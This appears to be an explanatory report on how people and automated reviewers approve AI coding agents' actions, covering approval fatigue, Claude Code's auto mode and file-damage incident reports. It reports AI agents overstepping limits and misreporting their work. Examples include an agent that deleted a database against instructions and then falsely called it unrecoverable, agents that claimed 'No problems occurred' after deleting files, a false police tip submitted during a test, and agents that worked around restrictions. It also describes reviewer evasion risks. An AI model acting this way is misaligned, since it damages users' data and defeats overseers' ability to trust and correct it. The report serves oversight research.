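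Browser makers faced the same problem with security warnings. A survey of 21 agent systems by Wang and colleagues says that users click through more than 90% of warnings about a website's encryption. *Alice in Warningland*, a 2013 field study by Akhawe and Felt, found lower and more varied rates across more than 25 million warnings. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past 33% of encryption warnings in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. Users evidently heeded some warnings, and the difference between browsers suggests that the design mattered. But these figures, too, are counts of clicks, and continuing is sensible when a warning is a false alarm.

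To tell warranted trust from fatigue, a company would need someone to judge a sample of requests independently, so that it could report *H* and *F* separately. It would also help to know how long users look at each prompt and whether they approve fewer requests after a change makes the agent worse. The company could measure *F* directly by planting requests known to be harmful.

### One dangerous command in a session of routine ones

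Anthropic commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The software never ran the command, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also gave these commands to auto mode, in which an AI model decides what to allow.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
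|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers rejected 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, so these testers would have added almost no protection beyond auto mode's.

In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people who saw only a short description approved 55% of harmful proposals. Anthropic's testers approved 86%. The prompts and participants differed, but the gap is also consistent with approval fatigue, because half of Hossain and colleagues' proposals were harmful, whereas Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among routine ones.

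The rejection rate also fell during the session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue would produce this pattern. However, people who click quickly get through more prompts, so part of the fall could be because fast clickers made up more of the group that reached 50.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, which may have made them careless. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic does not report how often they rejected harmless prompts. If they rejected 3% of them, as ordinary users did, their *d′* would be about 0.8 and their threshold *c* about −1.5, which would mean that they had some ability to recognise danger but an extreme tendency to approve.

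### Experience, automatic approval and interruptions

Supervision changes as people get used to an agent. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between the user's message and when it stops.

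Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. A user who approves every action has little need to interrupt, so it makes sense that the two figures rise together. But more interruptions do not necessarily mean better supervision. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by reason, and only 32% were to provide missing context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. If experienced users had the same mix of reasons, they would correct the agent or add context in about three turns out of 100.

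These figures don't show how many turns needed a correction. Users with 750 sessions are also an unusual group, because people who found the agent unreliable may have left long before. Anthropic notes that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and may have had time to change settings that originally required approval for every action.

The records allow a rough version of Jacovi and colleagues' test for warranted trust. Each new model changes how capable the agent is, so reliance based on capability should change too. The longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that greater capability was not the only cause. Users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements could also have contributed. The smooth rise does not prove that the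 extra reliance was unwarranted, since people may need weeks to discover what a new model can do.

Some evidence from Anthropic's own staff points to better results. Between August and December, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is consistent with warranted reliance, but Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and the intervention figures cover sessions of every difficulty, not only the hardest tasks.

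Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls that customers' agents made through its programming interface. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Participants in Apple's study most wanted to approve this kind of action. If the estimate is right, an agent that asked only before irreversible actions would ask about once in 125 tool calls. The estimate depends on Claude's reading of each call. Also, half of the calls were for software engineering, where users can undo many actions, so an agent that mostly handles email would have to ask more often.

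### Letting software approve

Claude Code originally asked for permission before every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The company introduced auto mode in March 2026 and in August made it the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. In October, it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

In auto mode, actions that only read information run immediately, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later. A separate model checks riskier actions. It first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it flagged. If it blocks an action, the agent tries a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions manually.

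The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed these so that the agent could not persuade the reviewer to approve an action, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. In tests, the reviewer was worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request when it also received the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls.

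Anthropic tested this first version on real harmless actions and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. The *d′* values are calculated from this version's error rates.

| | Quick decision only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Discrimination, *d′* | 2.9 | 3.6 |

The second stage made the system better at telling the two kinds of action apart but also more lenient. There were only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. When the model missed a case, it had usually identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" does not authorise the agent to overwrite the history of a shared project. The user knows what they meant and could correct this mistake, but only if the question reaches them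 and they read it.

Anthropic described the first version as arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, though the study with 1,053 testers suggests that few people do. The company still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages cover only flagged sessions, not all sessions. If auto mode sessions were three times as likely to be flagged, for example, they would be more likely to contain serious harm overall. Users also choose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

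Willison (2026), a software developer commenting on the announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constant approval requests do not produce safe behaviour. But Willison points to the 11% of dangerous commands that auto mode missed and asks for more independent confirmation. One worry is a malicious software package whose instructions look like an ordinary step for running tests.

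Wang and colleagues argued from their April 2026 survey that no deployed system relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe, and took this as evidence that human participation was indispensable. Four months later, under a new default, Claude Code users on most plans would normally see a prompt only when the software referred a decision to them. This default will make future usage data harder to interpret, since a session without manual approval will no longer show that the user chose to trust the agent.

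### What other products ask

Coding agents differ even in their rules for simple file changes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules that six agents apply to their built-in file tools. The row for Claude Code describes its manual mode.

| Agent | Changing a project file | Files outside the project | Sandbox for shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|
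| Claude Code | Asks | Asks | Optional |
| Codex CLI | Allows | Asks to read, blocks changes | On, with a fallback |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks | None |
| Gemini CLI | Asks | Blocks | Optional |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows | On, with a fallback |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks | Blocks | Optional |

A sandbox limits which files a command can reach. "With a fallback" means that if a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent can ask to run it outside. Someone who moves from Claude Code's manual mode to Cursor will stop seeing prompts for file changes, but the changes are not necessarily safer.

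The rules in the middle two columns are also easy to get around. An agent that is barred from deleting a file with its built-in tool may be able to delete it with a shell command. Most products therefore check the wording of shell commands as well, but many different commands can delete the same file.

Products also vary in how much control they give users over automatic review. Michael and Roesner found that Codex's reviewer was off by default and easy to switch on or off, though it applied to every tool in a session at once. In the Claude chatbot, they could not disable the hidden review behind "Needs approval" without blocking the tool or removing access to it. ChatGPT's agent mode opened Gmail without a permission prompt, although the ordinary chat required permission to use it.

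When OpenAI's Dots buy something, the security check in ChatGPT Wallet is good evidence that the account holder approved the payment, but not that they read the list of items or noticed the bonito.

Little published evidence seems to favour one of these sets of defaults over another. Anthropic's comparison of manual and automatic approval is an exception, but it covers only the company's own product and does not test whether a better approval prompt would have helped people catch more problems.

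### Reports of damaged files

Public complaints show some of what happens when these protections fail. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of coding agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where developers report software faults, and the rest from social media, forums, blogs and a database of security flaws. Of these reports, 158 described actual harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described a weakness with no demonstrated effect.

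User review was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do. Some reports fell into both groups. The model was a factor in 168 reports and the software around it in 218, so user review was rarely the only factor.

An approval prompt can obscure even a simple action. When a Codex user asked the agent to replace the word "hello" in a file, the prompt showed a dense line of code that checked whether the file existed, made the change and searched for the result. It also included an option to stop being asked about that type of editing command. A short command can be just as uninformative. "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in the file to run.

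Agents often failed to report the damage. Among cases where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% and made false statements about events in 11%. One agent reported "No problems occurred" immediately after deleting a file. Among cases where the outcome was known, 40% involved data or secrets that nobody could fully recover.

These numbers do not show how often agents damage files, because nobody counted the sessions without damage. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Cursor in 37, but Claude Code may have had more users, or users who were more likely to post on GitHub. Automatic approval was on in 80 of 290 reports (28%), and 25% of Claude Code sessions started with prompts off. The similar percentages do not establish that switching prompts off adds little risk, because the reports cover 13 products and an earlier period, and sessions without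 prompts may involve longer or safer work. A comparison would need the number of sessions in each mode, similar tasks and a way of finding damage that does not rely on complaints.

Relying on complaints also distorts the figures on detection, because a user who never notices a missing file does not report it. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of cases where this was known. The cases in which the victim remained unaware came from security researchers.

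Zhong and colleagues propose showing users the effects of commands instead of their wording. Their system, YoloFS, holds an agent's file changes in a temporary layer until the user accepts them. It asks beforehand only about sensitive access that can't be undone, such as reading a password file. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, agents that could see what their commands had changed corrected the damage in eight. In the other three, the agent mistook the changes for part of the task, so the user would have to spot them in the final review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as usual (99%) with fewer interruptions for the user.

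### What people could see when something went wrong

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database during development work. Wang and colleagues attribute this to settings that gave the agent permission to change live data. Jason Lemkin, the investor building the app, had told the agent to make no further changes. He learned of the deletion only afterwards, so he could not stop it. The agent then told him that the data could not be restored, but the restoration worked. A more trusting user could have believed the agent and given up on the data.

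Anthropic describes a case from its own staff's use of Claude. Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next, so the user learned of the problem while the report was still private and had a specific decision to make.

In the most striking case in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), no user was watching. On July 18, 2026, an automated test had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. Claude submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description.

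The test's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. But they "did not rule out form submissions", according to the passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Because the rule against destructive submissions was general, whether it covered a false tip depended on the model's judgment. Requiring approval before every form submission would have avoided relying on that judgment, but only if someone had been there to answer the prompt.

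The police did not notice the tip because their system marked it as spam. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic had a record of the tip from the first night but found it in the test logs only on September 28, 72 days later. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip when Anthropic told them on October 7. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

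Anthropic judged that this case and the others it had found had minimal real-world impact. In most of them, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch such behaviour.
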